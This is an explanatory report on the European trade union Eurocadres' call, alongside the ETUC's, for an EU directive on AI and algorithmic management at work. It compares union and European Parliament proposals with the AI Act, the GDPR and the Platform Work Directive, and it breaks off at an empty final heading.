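# Eurocadres' call for an EU directive on artificial intelligence at work

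## Who Eurocadres is and how its call for a directive arose

Eurocadres is a European trade union organisation for professionals and managers, based in Brussels. In November 2023 its General Assembly endorsed a resolution titled "Legislation needed on AI at work". The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), the umbrella body of Europe's national union confederations, had asked for an EU directive on the subject in December 2022. Both organisations think the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, does too little to protect workers. The European Commission is now preparing a Quality Jobs Act, whose subjects include AI at work.

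### Membership and standing

Eurocadres, in full the Council of European Professional and Managerial Staff, works under the auspices of the ETUC. According to Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on living and working conditions, it represents the professional and managerial staff in the ETUC's affiliated unions. Eurocadres defines these staff by the first two groups of the international classification of occupations, which cover senior officials, managers and professionals. The definition therefore includes an engineer with no subordinates as well as the head of a department.

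*Our Positions*, a page on Eurocadres' website, describes the organisation as a trade union voice for almost six million professionals and managers. That figure is partly an estimate, because some affiliates keep exact counts of such members while others supply estimates. Eurocadres has 49 affiliates in 21 of the EU's 27 member states, and none in Croatia, Cyprus, Ireland, Lithuania, Slovakia or Slovenia. Eurofound puts the ETUC at 45 million members, in 92 national confederations from 39 countries. Adding the two membership figures would count people twice, because Eurocadres speaks for a group within the ETUC's own unions.

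Eurocadres' older web page *The Trade Union Movement for European Professional and Managerial Staff* describes the organisation as "associated with the ETUC". The phrase fits because Eurocadres has its own president, assembly and policy positions, as well as its own role in EU lawmaking. Under Article 154 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Commission must consult the European social partners, meaning the employers' and workers' organisations at EU level, before it proposes social legislation. It consults them first on the possible direction of EU action and then on the content. The partners may then choose to negotiate an agreement, which the Council can turn into binding law under Article 155.

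Eurofound counts three cross-industry organisations that may take part in this process on the employees' side: the ETUC, Eurocadres and CEC European Managers. CEC is a smaller body for managers, with which Eurocadres set up a liaison committee in 1999. As one of the three, Eurocadres can answer the Commission in its own name, most recently in the second consultation on the Quality Jobs Act, which the European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) announced on 20 July.

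Eurocadres carries less weight than the ETUC. Eurofound's *Representativeness of the social partners in European cross-industry social dialogue* (2023) lists the ETUC and three employers' organisations as the most representative of the partners it compared, but not Eurocadres. A call from Eurocadres is best read as the view of one occupational group, which is unusual in a union movement because many of its members supervise other people.

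### Algorithmic management and the law around it

Algorithmic management is the use of automated systems, with or without AI, to monitor or evaluate workers or to make or support decisions about them. For example, a supermarket's rota program forecasts the number of customers for each hour, combines the forecast with the staff's past sales and absences, and proposes who works when. The manager approves the plan with a click. A cashier who loses her Saturday shift may never learn that the program counted two days of sick leave against her, and the manager may not know either. The effect on her is the same whether the program learned from data or follows rules written by a programmer, so the ETUC wants a law on "algorithmic systems", not on AI alone.

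Such tools are now used well beyond delivery apps. In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, the labour lawyers Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) describe employers who use them to allocate tasks, set shifts, assess performance, influence pay and recommend disciplinary measures. They cite a Eurobarometer survey of October 2026 in which 42 per cent of the small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies that responded already used AI or algorithmic management.

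EU law already covers parts of this. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the processing of personal data, including at work, and restricts certain automated decisions. But as Aloisi and De Stefano point out, an employer can comply with it and still impose unreasonable targets or unfair schedules. The AI Act classes certain employment systems as high-risk and requires transparency and human oversight for them, but it does not protect workers whose employer uses software outside the Act's definition of AI. The rota program may well fall outside that definition.

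The Platform Work Directive of 2024 comes closest to what the unions want. It created the EU's first duties of algorithmic transparency, according to the European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe*. People who find work through digital platforms, such as couriers and drivers, gain the right to be informed about automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions, and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rights into national law, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The directive does not cover workers such as supermarket cashiers, who work for their employer without a platform in between.

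The unions ask for a directive, which sets binding aims or minimum standards that each member state then writes into its own law. A regulation, such as the GDPR or the AI Act, instead applies directly and in the same words across the EU. In labour law, a directive leaves room for national differences. For example, one country can meet a standard through works councils and another through agreements with trade unions.

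ETUC (2022) chose Article 153 of the treaty as the legal basis. This article lets the EU adopt minimum requirements in listed fields, including working conditions, health and safety at work, and the information and consultation of workers. Countries may keep stricter rules. The article does not cover pay or the right to strike, so a directive based on it could require an employer to explain a program that influences bonuses, but it could hardly set the bonuses. The European Parliament (2025) relied on the same article, together with Article 16 on data protection, in its resolution of 17 December 2025.

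The AI Act, by contrast, is based mainly on Article 114, which is meant for single-market legislation and excludes rules on the rights and interests of employed persons. The ETUC reads this to mean that no amendment by Parliament or the Council could have turned the Act into a labour law. This is the confederation's most durable argument, because it does not depend on the details of any draft.

### From ethical AI to a call for legislation

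Eurocadres had repeatedly called for dedicated EU laws before it turned to AI. The resolutions on its website include one from October 2017 that called EU-wide protection for whistleblowers urgent and one from October 2019 titled "Psychosocial risks need their own directive". Whistleblower protection was its main campaign priority for some years, according to the Whistleblowing International Network's *Eurocadres (Europe)*.

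Eurocadres' work on AI began with a resolution of 15 October 2020 titled "Professionals & Managers' Social Responsibility for an Ethical AI". In another list on its website, *our-positions in Corporate Social Responsability*, Eurocadres places the resolution beside papers on corporate due diligence. Judging only by the title and this category, the emphasis then was on the conduct of the people who develop, buy and run AI systems, whereas the 2023 title is addressed to lawmakers.

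In June 2020 the ETUC and the employers' organisations BusinessEurope, SGI Europe and SMEunited signed a voluntary framework agreement on digitalisation. Eurocadres took part in the negotiations. The agreement covers digital skills, connecting and disconnecting, AI under human control, and human dignity and surveillance. It is "autonomous", meaning that the signatories' national members carry it out without the backing of an EU law. The social partners did not use the stronger route under Article 155, by which the Council had turned their earlier agreements on parental leave, part-time work and fixed-term work into directives.

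Eurocadres then ran a two-year project with EU funding to help unions of professionals and managers apply the agreement, and planned four workshops. The project produced a practical guide, Helmerich's *Shaping Digitalisation and Ensuring Employees' Rights*. In its preface, dated September 2022, Eurocadres president Nayla Glaise wrote that the lack of a real European framework had been a handicap in many sectors and companies. She hoped that the agreement would help most where relations between unions and employers were difficult.

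The guide's chapter on AI and surveillance explains how to check any digital system at work. Staff or their representatives ask how the system works and whether it uses personal data, compare it with their rights under the GDPR, carry out a data protection impact assessment, and then decide what to demand. An annex adds a checklist for ethical AI, based on seven requirements from a Commission expert group. Its items include whether the people concerned get a clear explanation of the system's decisions and whether humans can reverse or override them. Helmerich also included a chapter on leadership, a subject outside the framework agreement, because it matters so much to Eurocadres' members. According to the chapter, managers need enough training to tell technology that helps their staff from technology that merely controls them.

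This method works within the law as it stood in 2022 and has clear limits. A GDPR check catches problems with personal data, but for other problems the last step, deciding on demands, has force only where a union can bargain. The guide's good example comes from the Finnish finance sector, whose collective agreement already covered digitalisation and AI. A bank employee in a country with weak unions could fill in the same checklist and have nobody to give it to. There is no documentation of whether the project moved Eurocadres towards legislation, but the experience is a plausible reason why an organisation that had helped negotiate the voluntary approach came to want a binding one.

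The ETUC acted first, when its Executive Committee adopted the resolution for a directive on algorithmic systems at work on 6 December 2022. The AI Act was still a draft, and most of the ETUC's criticism concerned that draft. It objected that providers of high-risk employment software would certify their own compliance, against standards written by private bodies under business influence. The draft gave transparency rights only to the users of a system, which at work means employers, and gave trade unions and works councils no right to information or consultation. The ETUC also feared that the regulation would override national law, because its opening recital aimed to stop member states from restricting the use of AI unless the regulation allowed it. A national rule that gives staff a say over new software might count as such a restriction.

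One of its examples came from contact centres, where software can infer an agent's mood from conversations with callers and feed the result into the performance review, without accounting for a death in the agent's family. Parliament later amended the draft in the workers' favour. The ETUC welcomed the changes but argued in *AI*, its statement on the vote, that weaknesses in both Parliament's and the Council's positions showed the need for a separate directive.

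Some of the 2022 criticism no longer applies. In a legal analysis of the final AI Act, Cristofolini finds ambiguities and loopholes but reads the Act as a minimum framework that leaves room for more favourable provisions and for collective agreements. That reading largely answers the fear about national law. The legislators also banned most systems that infer emotions at the workplace, which makes the contact centre a weaker example than it was, and required employers to inform staff and their representatives before using a high-risk system. The ETUC's remaining case is narrower. Providers of employment software still mostly assess themselves, the Act requires employers to inform workers but not to consult them, and it does not cover tools without AI.

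Eurocadres followed with its own resolution on 16 November 2023, about three weeks before Parliament and the Council reached their political agreement on the AI Act. Its web page for the resolution, Eurocadres' *Legislation needed on AI at work* (2023), gives the title, the date and a line on the General Assembly's endorsement, but not the text. The detailed demands are therefore the ETUC's. Eurocadres shares their general aim but cannot be assumed to support each one.

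Eurocadres gives a little more of its reasoning in *AI Act's impact analysed in online event* (2024), a report on a webinar of 23 January 2024. It observes that the Act treats AI mostly as a product. According to the part on workplaces, which covers a talk by Eurocadres' vice-president Käthe Munk Ryom, the Act does not deal with all the risks to workers, though it offers other ways to tackle problematic or unethical uses. Further legislation, supported by training and assessment tools, should close potential loopholes. Eurocadres added that it would continue to call for "a European directive on algorithmic management". This wording is broader than the title of November 2023, which mentions only AI, and brings its call close to the ETUC's. A law on AI alone could again fail to cover the supermarket's rota program.

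The ETUC returned to the subject after the AI Act had entered into force and the Platform Work Directive had become law. In its resolution of 4–5 March, *Artificial Intelligence for Workers, Not Just for Profit* (2025), the ETUC's Executive Committee repeated the 2022 call and put it first in a list that ranges from copyright to the energy use of data centres. The ETUC considered the platform directive's chapter on algorithmic management a strong foundation for a law covering all workplaces, but thought the AI Act lacked protections specific to the workplace. It also condemned the Commission's decision, announced the month before, to withdraw a planned directive on AI liability, arguing that without the directive people would find it harder to seek redress after a biased hiring decision or an unfair dismissal.

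In May 2026 a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, narrowed the AI Act by removing machinery from its directly applicable rules for high-risk systems. The Commission has until August 2028 to put equivalent safeguards into the separate law on machinery, as Ståhl and Romani (2026) explain in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*. Their example of the risk to workers is a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague. The change affects machine safety, not software for hiring or appraisal, so it adds little to the argument about algorithmic management.

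## Consulting workers before deployment and limiting surveillance

The ETUC wants workers' representatives involved before an employer starts using a system, while it is still easy to change. Its 2022 resolution explained how, and ETUC (2026) extended the demands in a reply to the Commission's first consultation on the Quality Jobs Act. The European Parliament's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) recommends usually milder rules on most of the same points.

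### From the first notice to the next update

The ETUC would ideally involve unions while developers are still designing the software, but its firm demand is for information before deployment, before substantial changes, during updates and at any time on request. Parliament would require employers to inform workers and their representatives in writing about systems in use or planned. Employers would have to do this by a worker's first day, before any change that substantially affects working conditions, and whenever either group asks. Job applicants would learn about automated systems when they apply.

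The AI Act requires employers to inform staff before using a high-risk system, but this helps the supermarket cashier only if the rota program counts as AI. Even then, the employer only has to announce the system. In practice, staff are not always informed. In a Eurobarometer survey that Parliament cites, fewer than half of people in work said their employer had informed them about its use of digital technologies, while more than half of employers and managers said they had informed staff. Only 18 per cent of people in work said they had received a detailed explanation.

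The ETUC has a long list of what the employer should disclose. It includes:

- the data used to train the system
- the data the system processes, how it does so, and who has access
- where, why and for how long the employer stores the data
- which jobs the system affects, and how it changes their demands and stress
- what training staff need
- whether the system discriminates or creates new health risks.

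A union that put these questions to the supermarket should find out that the rota program counts sick days. Parliament's shorter list covers the system's purpose and functioning, the decisions it influences, the categories of data, the effects on working conditions, human oversight and training. The description only has to include what workers need to do their jobs, understand how the system affects decisions about them and exercise their rights. An employer could cite that limit to avoid disclosing how much weight the program gives each factor.

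The ETUC would require employers to assess the risks before deployment and regularly afterwards, with the full involvement of unions and workers' representatives. This "algorithmic impact assessment" would cover working conditions, fundamental rights and equality. The AI Act also requires a fundamental rights assessment, but the ETUC points out that only a limited category of users must do one. It wants its own requirement to apply to every employer, regardless of size.

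This demand is in some tension with the ETUC's criticism of self-assessment under the AI Act, because the employer would assess its own system. The 2022 resolution also asks for an independent assessment of rights and equality, but doesn't specify who would conduct it. Apart from that, the check on the employer depends on whether the representatives understand the system well enough to challenge the result. Parliament asks for less, with employers adding algorithmic management to their existing health and safety assessments in cooperation with the representatives.

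Few shop stewards can examine a statistical model, so the ETUC wants a right to appoint outside experts at the employer's expense. The Platform Work Directive already lets platform workers' representatives choose an expert when they need one, and platforms with more than 250 workers in a country must cover reasonable costs. Parliament mentions experts only as one of the subjects for consultation and does not say who pays. Its recommendations on experts fall short of the platform directive, although Parliament wants the new law to protect workers at least as well as that directive does.

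Parliament would apply Directive 2002/14, the EU's general framework for informing and consulting employees, to algorithmic management. The directive requires employers to consult employee representatives, with a view to reaching an agreement, on decisions likely to lead to substantial changes in work organisation or contractual relations. The representatives have no veto, so the employer decides if the two sides still disagree.

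The ETUC's 2022 resolution went further on monitoring. It would let employers monitor workers with algorithms only if they proved a justified interest and reached an agreement with a union or workers' representatives, who would in effect have a veto. In its 2026 list, the confederation left out this condition and asked more generally for stronger bargaining rights. For other systems, the 2022 resolution would let representatives demand adjustments or restrictions, but it does not specify what happens if the employer refuses.

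Software also changes after consultation ends. Suppose the supermarket's supplier sends an update that starts ranking cashiers by scanning speed. Under Directive 2002/14, the employer could argue that a routine update is not a substantial change. Parliament wants to rule out that argument by automatically requiring consultation on any new system or update that directly affects pay, evaluation, working arrangements, task allocation or working time. The ETUC maintains that introducing AI systems for employment is already a substantial change under the directive. If that is right, Parliament's rule would mostly make an existing duty harder to avoid.

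The lack of consultation in small firms is a bigger gap. Directive 2002/14 applies only to undertakings with at least 50 employees or establishments with at least 20, whichever threshold the member state chooses. Because Parliament ties consultation to that directive, a shop with ten employees would have to inform them about its rota program but probably wouldn't have to consult them.

### Why unions also want to bargain

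According to Aloisi and De Stefano, telling workers about a system shortly before its installation gives them no real influence, so collective bargaining must cover its introduction and design. A collective agreement binds the employer. If a supermarket agrees with the union that its rota program will ignore sick leave, the union can enforce that promise, whereas it may have nothing to enforce after a consultation.

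Bargaining could also cover wages, which EU law based on Article 153 could not set. The ETUC wants employers to share the profits from AI with workers, for example through higher wages or shorter hours without loss of pay. It adds that very few agreements on AI exist so far, because employers are reluctant to negotiate and workers are not always aware of the issue.

In Austria, Germany and the Netherlands, employers generally need the works council's approval, not just its opinion, before they introduce technology to monitor employees. The ETUC's 2022 condition for monitoring would therefore have extended an existing national practice across the EU.

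Milanez, in *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, tested for the OECD whether employers lose the benefits of the technology by consulting workers, as they might fear. In a laboratory experiment at three German manufacturing firms, participants worked with a simulated algorithmic management system whose settings affected both productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives then discussed how to design the system. They agreed on designs that, in the participants' judgement, preserved the productivity gains while improving job quality.

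This evidence is encouraging but thin. Nobody tested the agreed design on a real production line, so the productivity result is an opinion shared by people who had just reached a compromise. Aloisi and De Stefano slightly overstate this result when they write that consultation "preserved productivity gains". Three firms from one sector and one country cannot represent Europe, and Milanez calls for further tests with more participants, sectors and countries.

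The choice of Germany also matters because a German manager who consults about monitoring knows that the works council can usually block it, and so has a good reason to compromise. Consultation without that power might go differently, so the experiment may support the unions' wish for bargaining rights better than it supports Parliament's milder proposal.

An earlier OECD study, *The impact of AI on the workplace*, also found that worker consultation was associated with better outcomes for workers. It drew on surveys of employers and workers in manufacturing and finance in seven countries. The surveys cannot show that consultation caused these outcomes, because employers who consult workers may also be better employers in other respects.

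### Which data and practices would be off limits

The unions want some practices banned outright rather than left to negotiation. The ETUC would forbid employers to collect data outside working hours or the workplace, from private rooms, or from private conversations, especially those with workers' representatives. It would also ban data on emotional and psychological states, and systems that predict whether someone will join a union or how they behave politically. The 2026 list adds data on trade union membership, and would also prohibit scores and rankings of workers where they lead to discrimination or more intense work.

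Parliament recommends a similar list, which would also apply to recruitment. Employers could not collect, store, sell or otherwise process:

- data on workers' emotional, psychological or neurological states or cognitive activity, or their biometric data
- private communications, including exchanges with colleagues and representatives, unless a legal obligation or someone's vital interests require it
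- data from off-duty time or private spaces, or real-time location outside working hours or beyond what a task strictly requires
- data for predicting whether workers will exercise fundamental rights, such as joining a union or bargaining collectively
- the sensitive data that the GDPR calls special categories, such as health, ethnic origin, religion and union membership, and anything inferred about them.

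Much of this follows the Platform Work Directive, which already bars platforms from processing data on workers' emotional states, private conversations and time off. For example, a courier's app may not track her after her shift. Parliament would extend this protection to a salaried sales representative with a company phone.

The AI Act already bans most emotion recognition at work, but the ETUC notes that other forms of biometric recognition remain allowed. The ETUC sees a grey area between the two. For example, a camera that checks whether a driver's eyes are open measures something close to a mental state.

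The GDPR is broader. It requires a legal basis for any processing of personal data, limits collection to what is necessary for the purpose, and prohibits processing special categories of data unless an exception applies. Permanent tracking of an employee's private life would usually fail these tests, but they have to be applied case by case, and the employer makes the first judgement. Under a ban on named practices, tracking the sales representative would be illegal whatever reason the company gave.

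The GDPR accepts consent as a legal basis for processing personal data only if people give it freely, and an employee can hardly refuse when her boss asks to monitor her. Parliament therefore considers that consent should not justify automated monitoring or decision-making at work. The ETUC takes the same view and would replace consent with a collective agreement.

Parliament's last item needs better drafting. Health data are a special category, so the ban would stop the rota program from counting the cashier's sick days, which is surely the intention. Read literally, it would also stop the payroll office from recording those days to pay her. The GDPR has an exception for duties under employment law, and Parliament attached exceptions to its item on private communications but none to this one. The blanket ban on biometric data raises a similar problem for a laboratory that uses fingerprint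 locks to protect dangerous materials. A workable directive would have to specify which uses of such data it bans.

### How common monitoring is

Parliament notes that estimates of the share of EU companies using algorithmic management range from one-quarter to 80 per cent. The low figure comes from a study for the Commission by the Lithuanian agency Visionary Analytics, according to Euronews (2025), and the high one from an OECD survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. The estimates differ mainly because researchers count different things, which is also a problem in surveys of workers.

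The largest worker survey is by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from 70,316 people in all 27 member states. Interviewers reached them in late 2024 and early 2025 through a random sample of mobile phone numbers. Digital systems recorded the working hours of 37 per cent of workers and the entry and exit of 36 per cent, but these figures include electronic time clocks, which few unions would want to ban. Software automatically allocated the working time of 24 per cent. Monitoring of workers' location or computer activity was generally less common.

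Eurofound asked about algorithmic management, which is closer to the unions' concern, in its 2024 European Working Conditions Survey of more than 36,600 interviews in 35 countries. Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) reports that 19 per cent of EU employees say a computer program monitors their performance, 18 per cent that one allocates their tasks and 10 per cent that one determines their working hours. Parliament cites the same survey but gives a figure of 26.5 per cent for performance monitoring. Eurofound's own, lower figure is safer to use.

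The Flash Eurobarometer of October 2026 surveyed small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies about their use of AI and algorithmic management. EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) reports that 36 per cent of the companies interviewed use these tools to monitor performance and productivity. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) gives the same figure as a share of only the companies that already use such tools. The second reading must be correct, because 47 per cent reported using the tools for customer service, while only 42 per cent of all companies use them at all. Roughly 15 per cent of all the companies surveyed therefore use them to monitor performance and productivity.

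That is less dramatic than the headline figure and fairly close to what employees told Eurofound. Among companies, 49 per cent do not trust AI or automated systems with decisions about staff, though 75 per cent expect the technology to improve job quality.

### What monitoring is associated with

Eurofound found that employees under algorithmic management more often experience job strain, in which the job's demands exceed resources such as autonomy and support. The link was strongest for automated scheduling and performance monitoring, and weakest for task allocation. Among employees in strained jobs, those whose performance was monitored by software reported more exhaustion, more conflict between work and family, and less engagement. However, monitoring only slightly worsened the effects of strain, and automated scheduling seemed to ease them a little.

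Two studies use the Joint Research Centre's data. Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) associate algorithmic management with less autonomy, fewer chances to take a break and more stress, especially where software directs how and how fast people work. These outcomes tend to be worse when workers are exposed to several practices at once. Mariscal De Gante Martin, Gonzalez Vazquez and Fernandez Macias (2026), in *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work*, find the negative associations almost exclusively in central and eastern member states, with generally neutral results in western countries. They argue that labour market institutions are key to preventing the harm, which fits the unions' case for consultation, although the two groups of countries also differ in many other ways.

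All these findings are correlations. Employers may install monitoring where work is already hectic, or where regulators demand records, as in finance and transport. A one-time survey cannot separate these explanations from an effect of the software. The results support assessing risks before deployment more than they support a general ban on performance monitoring.

The evidence is weaker still for Eurocadres' members. Eurofound finds algorithmic management most common among clerical workers, technicians and machine operators, and less common among managers and professionals, though its summary gives no percentages for these occupations. Finance and information technology, which employ many professionals, are among the most affected sectors. Yet Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues found no significant link between worse working conditions and the combination most typical of finance and insurance,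 in which software tracks workers' activity and evaluates their performance. About 9 per cent of EU workers are in this group. The clear harms appeared where software tracked workers' location and directed their work, as in logistics, and among the 2 per cent of workers subject to every form of monitoring and algorithmic management.

Professionals who find work through online platforms face much closer surveillance. Eurofound and the European Labour Authority surveyed such workers, including software developers and online teachers. Three-quarters said their time was constantly tracked, two-thirds said their communications were monitored and half said their screens were monitored, according to WageIndicator's *Algorithmic control shapes platform work* (2026). These figures show what is technically possible in professional work, but they do not describe ordinary employees, and the Platform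 Work Directive already addresses platform workers.

Managers have a more direct stake because they use the systems. Parliament reports that in the OECD's survey of mid-level managers, 60 per cent believed that algorithmic management improved their own decisions, but nearly two-thirds had concerns about the tools they used. Unclear accountability for wrong decisions worried 28 per cent, while 27 per cent could not follow the logic of the system's decisions or recommendations, and the same share thought that it did not adequately protect workers' health.

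## Explaining, overseeing and contesting automated decisions

Consultation takes place before an employer starts using a system, and it does little to help a worker whom the system later rates badly. That worker has to find out what happened and get it corrected. FEPS, a think tank close to Europe's social democrats, warns that professionals in almost every sector can receive such ratings and miss a promotion because of them.

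The ETUC wants every worker to have a right to an explanation, to oversight by a competent person and to human review. EU law already contains versions of all three, but the GDPR's versions apply mainly to decisions that software makes alone. This excludes many decisions, because most current systems assist managers rather than replace them (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025).

### Learning how a system reached its result

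The ETUC wants employers to inform workers themselves, not only their representatives. In its 2022 resolution, it called for a plain-language notice covering the consequences of using the system, how far humans are involved and where to complain. Workers could then ask for a personal explanation, which the ETUC wanted in 2026 even when software only supported the decision. A supermarket cashier might learn from the notice that the rota program uses past absences, and from a personal explanation that she lost the Saturday shift because of two days of sick leave.

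Few workers get such specific information. In a Eurobarometer survey that the ETUC cites, 12 per cent said their employer had given them access to their personal data, and 6 per cent said they had seen the results of the automated analysis, though some of the others may never have asked.

In *Regulating AI at Work*, the Oxford law professor Adams-Prassl (2026) proposes the most detailed notice. Employers would list a system's inputs and their weights when someone applies for a job, again with the job offer, and then at least once a year. The notice should also be concise. These aims conflict when a program uses two hundred inputs, which is a good reason to put more effort into explaining individual decisions.

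The European Parliament recommends a right to a "meaningful and comprehensible" explanation, oral or written, within a reasonable time. It would apply to any decision that software made or substantially influenced and that affects essential aspects of the job. Parliament's examples are task allocation, performance evaluation, scheduling, pay and discipline. An explanation that left out the decisive factor could hardly count as meaningful, though employers would not have to publish every weight.

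The GDPR entitles workers to a copy of their personal data and, where a decision is automated, to meaningful information about the logic involved. The EU's Court of Justice clarified this right in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled that she must be able to understand which of her data the agency had used and how. Giving her a mathematical formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

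An explanation of this kind would be ideal for the cashier, but the GDPR guarantees it only for the automated decisions covered by its Article 22. Her manager approved the rota with a click, so Article 22 may not apply.

Article 86 of the AI Act fills part of this gap because it also applies when a person makes a decision based on a high-risk system's output. The employer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision if the decision significantly affects the worker and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

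Adams-Prassl argues that the Act gives individuals no meaningful rights, and Social Europe's open letter *Algorithmic management and the future of work in Europe* makes the same criticism. This is slightly too harsh, because Article 86 gives workers a right to an explanation. But the article gives them no right to a different decision, and no right at all if the software falls outside the Act's definition of AI. Workers may also have to wait for the right to an explanation, because in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk employment systems until December 2027 at the latest.

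### Putting a competent person in charge

The ETUC would allow algorithmic systems only as aids. A human would make every decision affecting the employment relationship, using criteria agreed with the union or workers' representatives, and could not justify a decision merely by citing the software's result.

In 2026 the ETUC added that employers should not use algorithmic systems at all for discipline, dismissal, demotion or performance-based sanctions. Read literally, this would forbid a manager to look at a performance score before dismissing someone. But the same demand cites the Platform Work Directive as the minimum level of protection, and that directive only requires that a human take the most serious decisions. The ETUC should clarify which it wants, because a ban on any use would be much harder to enforce, since managers cannot forget scores they have already seen.

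Under the European Parliament's recommendations, people with the necessary competence, training and authority would continuously oversee all decisions that software takes or supports, and could override them. A human would always have to decide on:

- hiring and dismissal
- renewing or not renewing a contract
- changes in pay
- disciplinary action.

Software could therefore still allocate tasks, set shifts and evaluate performance by itself, under supervision. The list of decisions reserved for humans does not include promotion. A human would have to grant a promotion because it normally raises pay, but software could refuse one because pay would stay the same. A directive should name promotion explicitly.

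Article 22 of the GDPR already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows them only where they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In December 2023, the Court of Justice made it much harder for an employer to argue that a manager's signature takes a decision outside the article. The case concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA, which had calculated a customer's credit score before a bank refused her a loan. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it.

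Adams-Prassl takes the SCHUFA ruling to cover any person who relies strongly on an automated output. If so, an employer cannot avoid Article 22 by having a manager sign whatever the software recommends. But the court did not say how strong the reliance must be. In that case, one company calculated the score and another used it, whereas an employer often does both. The worker also has to show how her manager used the score, but the employer holds most of the evidence.

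Article 22 may become weaker. The ETUC warned that the Commission's Digital Omnibus proposals of November 2025 would let companies automate important decisions without human control if the companies consider this necessary for a contract.

The AI Act instead regulates the oversight of systems. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can supervise them, and employers must assign this task to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. In *Towards a quality jobs act*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, Pape (2026) points out that the Act imposes fewer obligations on users of these systems than on their providers. The Act does not reserve any employment decision for a human.

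Under the Platform Work Directive, only a human may restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account or contract, or make a decision that causes equivalent harm. Platforms must assign enough staff to oversight and protect those staff from dismissal, discipline or other adverse treatment for overriding the system. Parliament's recommendations mention neither staffing nor this protection. They protect workers from retaliation for exercising their rights, but overruling a score is part of a manager's job rather than the exercise of a right. The omission is probably unintended, since Parliament wants at least the same level of protection as the platform directive.

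### Getting a decision corrected

The Platform Work Directive also has the most complete review procedure. If a platform blocks a courier's account, it must give her written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. She can discuss them with a contact person at the platform and then request a review. The platform has two weeks to send a precise, reasoned written reply. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is no longer possible, compensate her. It must also prevent similar decisions, if necessary by changing the system or no longer using it. She can request an explanation and a review even if the system only supported a human decision.

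The GDPR offers much less. A person can demand human intervention, express her point of view and contest a decision only if it was fully automated in the sense of Article 22. Anyone can have inaccurate personal data corrected, but the employer does not have to reconsider decisions based on those data.

The European Parliament would extend most of the platform procedure to all workers, without its deadlines. A worker who believed a decision had infringed her rights could request a review. If the review confirmed this, the employer would have to pay adequate compensation and take the necessary steps, which might include changing or abandoning the system. Workers or their representatives could also demand a review of the whole system if they had a justified concern about bias, faults or health risks. Such a review would be important when the same error affects hundreds of people, none of whom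 would complain alone.

However, the employer would review its own decision, and nothing in the recommendations prevents the same manager from carrying out the review. The ETUC therefore asked in 2022 for independent review and complaints mechanisms. In 2026 it also asked for a right to union representation, access to impartial dispute resolution and redress in court.

The ETUC's 2025 resolution calls for a right to "challenge and overturn" decisions. Taken literally, this would let workers cancel their own bad appraisals, which is probably more than the ETUC intends. It makes more sense as a right to have someone else overturn the decision if the complaint is justified.

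Parliament's version has a larger gap because it provides a remedy only where a decision infringed a right, and many bad decisions are mistaken without infringing one. Adams-Prassl proposes a right to accurate decisions, which would require employers to rectify a decision if the facts or reasons behind it were wrong, not only if they were unlawful.

### An invented example: the engineer who was passed over

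In an invented case, an engineer works for a lift manufacturer whose software scores each engineer from 0 to 100, based on completed tasks and met deadlines, and recommends everyone above 70 for promotion. She scores 61. Her score leaves out the four months she spent training two new colleagues, and it counts a project that the company cancelled as a missed deadline. The head of department has one afternoon to assess 40 engineers, about six minutes each. He approves the software's list unchanged, and she receives an email saying she was not selected.

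Under present law, she can start by requesting her personal data from the company under the GDPR. The company normally has one month to send it, including the score. She can have the entry about the cancelled project corrected, but this does not reopen the promotion round.

To contest the decision itself under Article 22, she must show that the head of department drew strongly on the score and that missing the promotion affects her significantly enough. The unchanged list would be excellent evidence, but it contains her colleagues' data, so the company will be reluctant to hand it over. If the company argues that her case differs from the SCHUFA case, she may need a court to settle the point.

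The AI Act expressly covers systems for decisions on promotion. If the software that scores an engineer for promotion counts as AI and the high-risk rules apply, her company must tell her about it and have a trained person oversee it. She can ask what part the score played if she believes the decision harms a fundamental right such as equal treatment. If the personnel department wrote the scoring formula by hand, the Act probably doesn't apply. The Act doesn't oblige the company to reconsider its decision in either case. The Platform Work Directive doesn't help her either, although a freelance engineer who finds work through a platform could expect a written reply to a request for review within two weeks.

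Parliament's rules would entitle her to an explanation because they cover performance evaluation, whether or not the software was AI and regardless of who signed the list. She would learn about the cancelled project and that she got no credit for training colleagues. She could then ask for a review. The false entry arguably infringes her right to accurate data. Giving no credit for training colleagues is unwise, but it probably infringes no right unless it disadvantages a group such as women or older engineers.

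Under the ETUC's demands, the head of department would have had to apply criteria agreed with the union, which might well have included training colleagues. He could not have relied on the score alone. She could take her union representative to the review and, if that failed, go to an independent body. The right to an accurate decision that Adams-Prassl proposes would help her with the cancelled project even if no other law did. None of these proposals guarantees her the promotion, and at best she gets a new decision based on correct information.

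### Managers on both sides of the score

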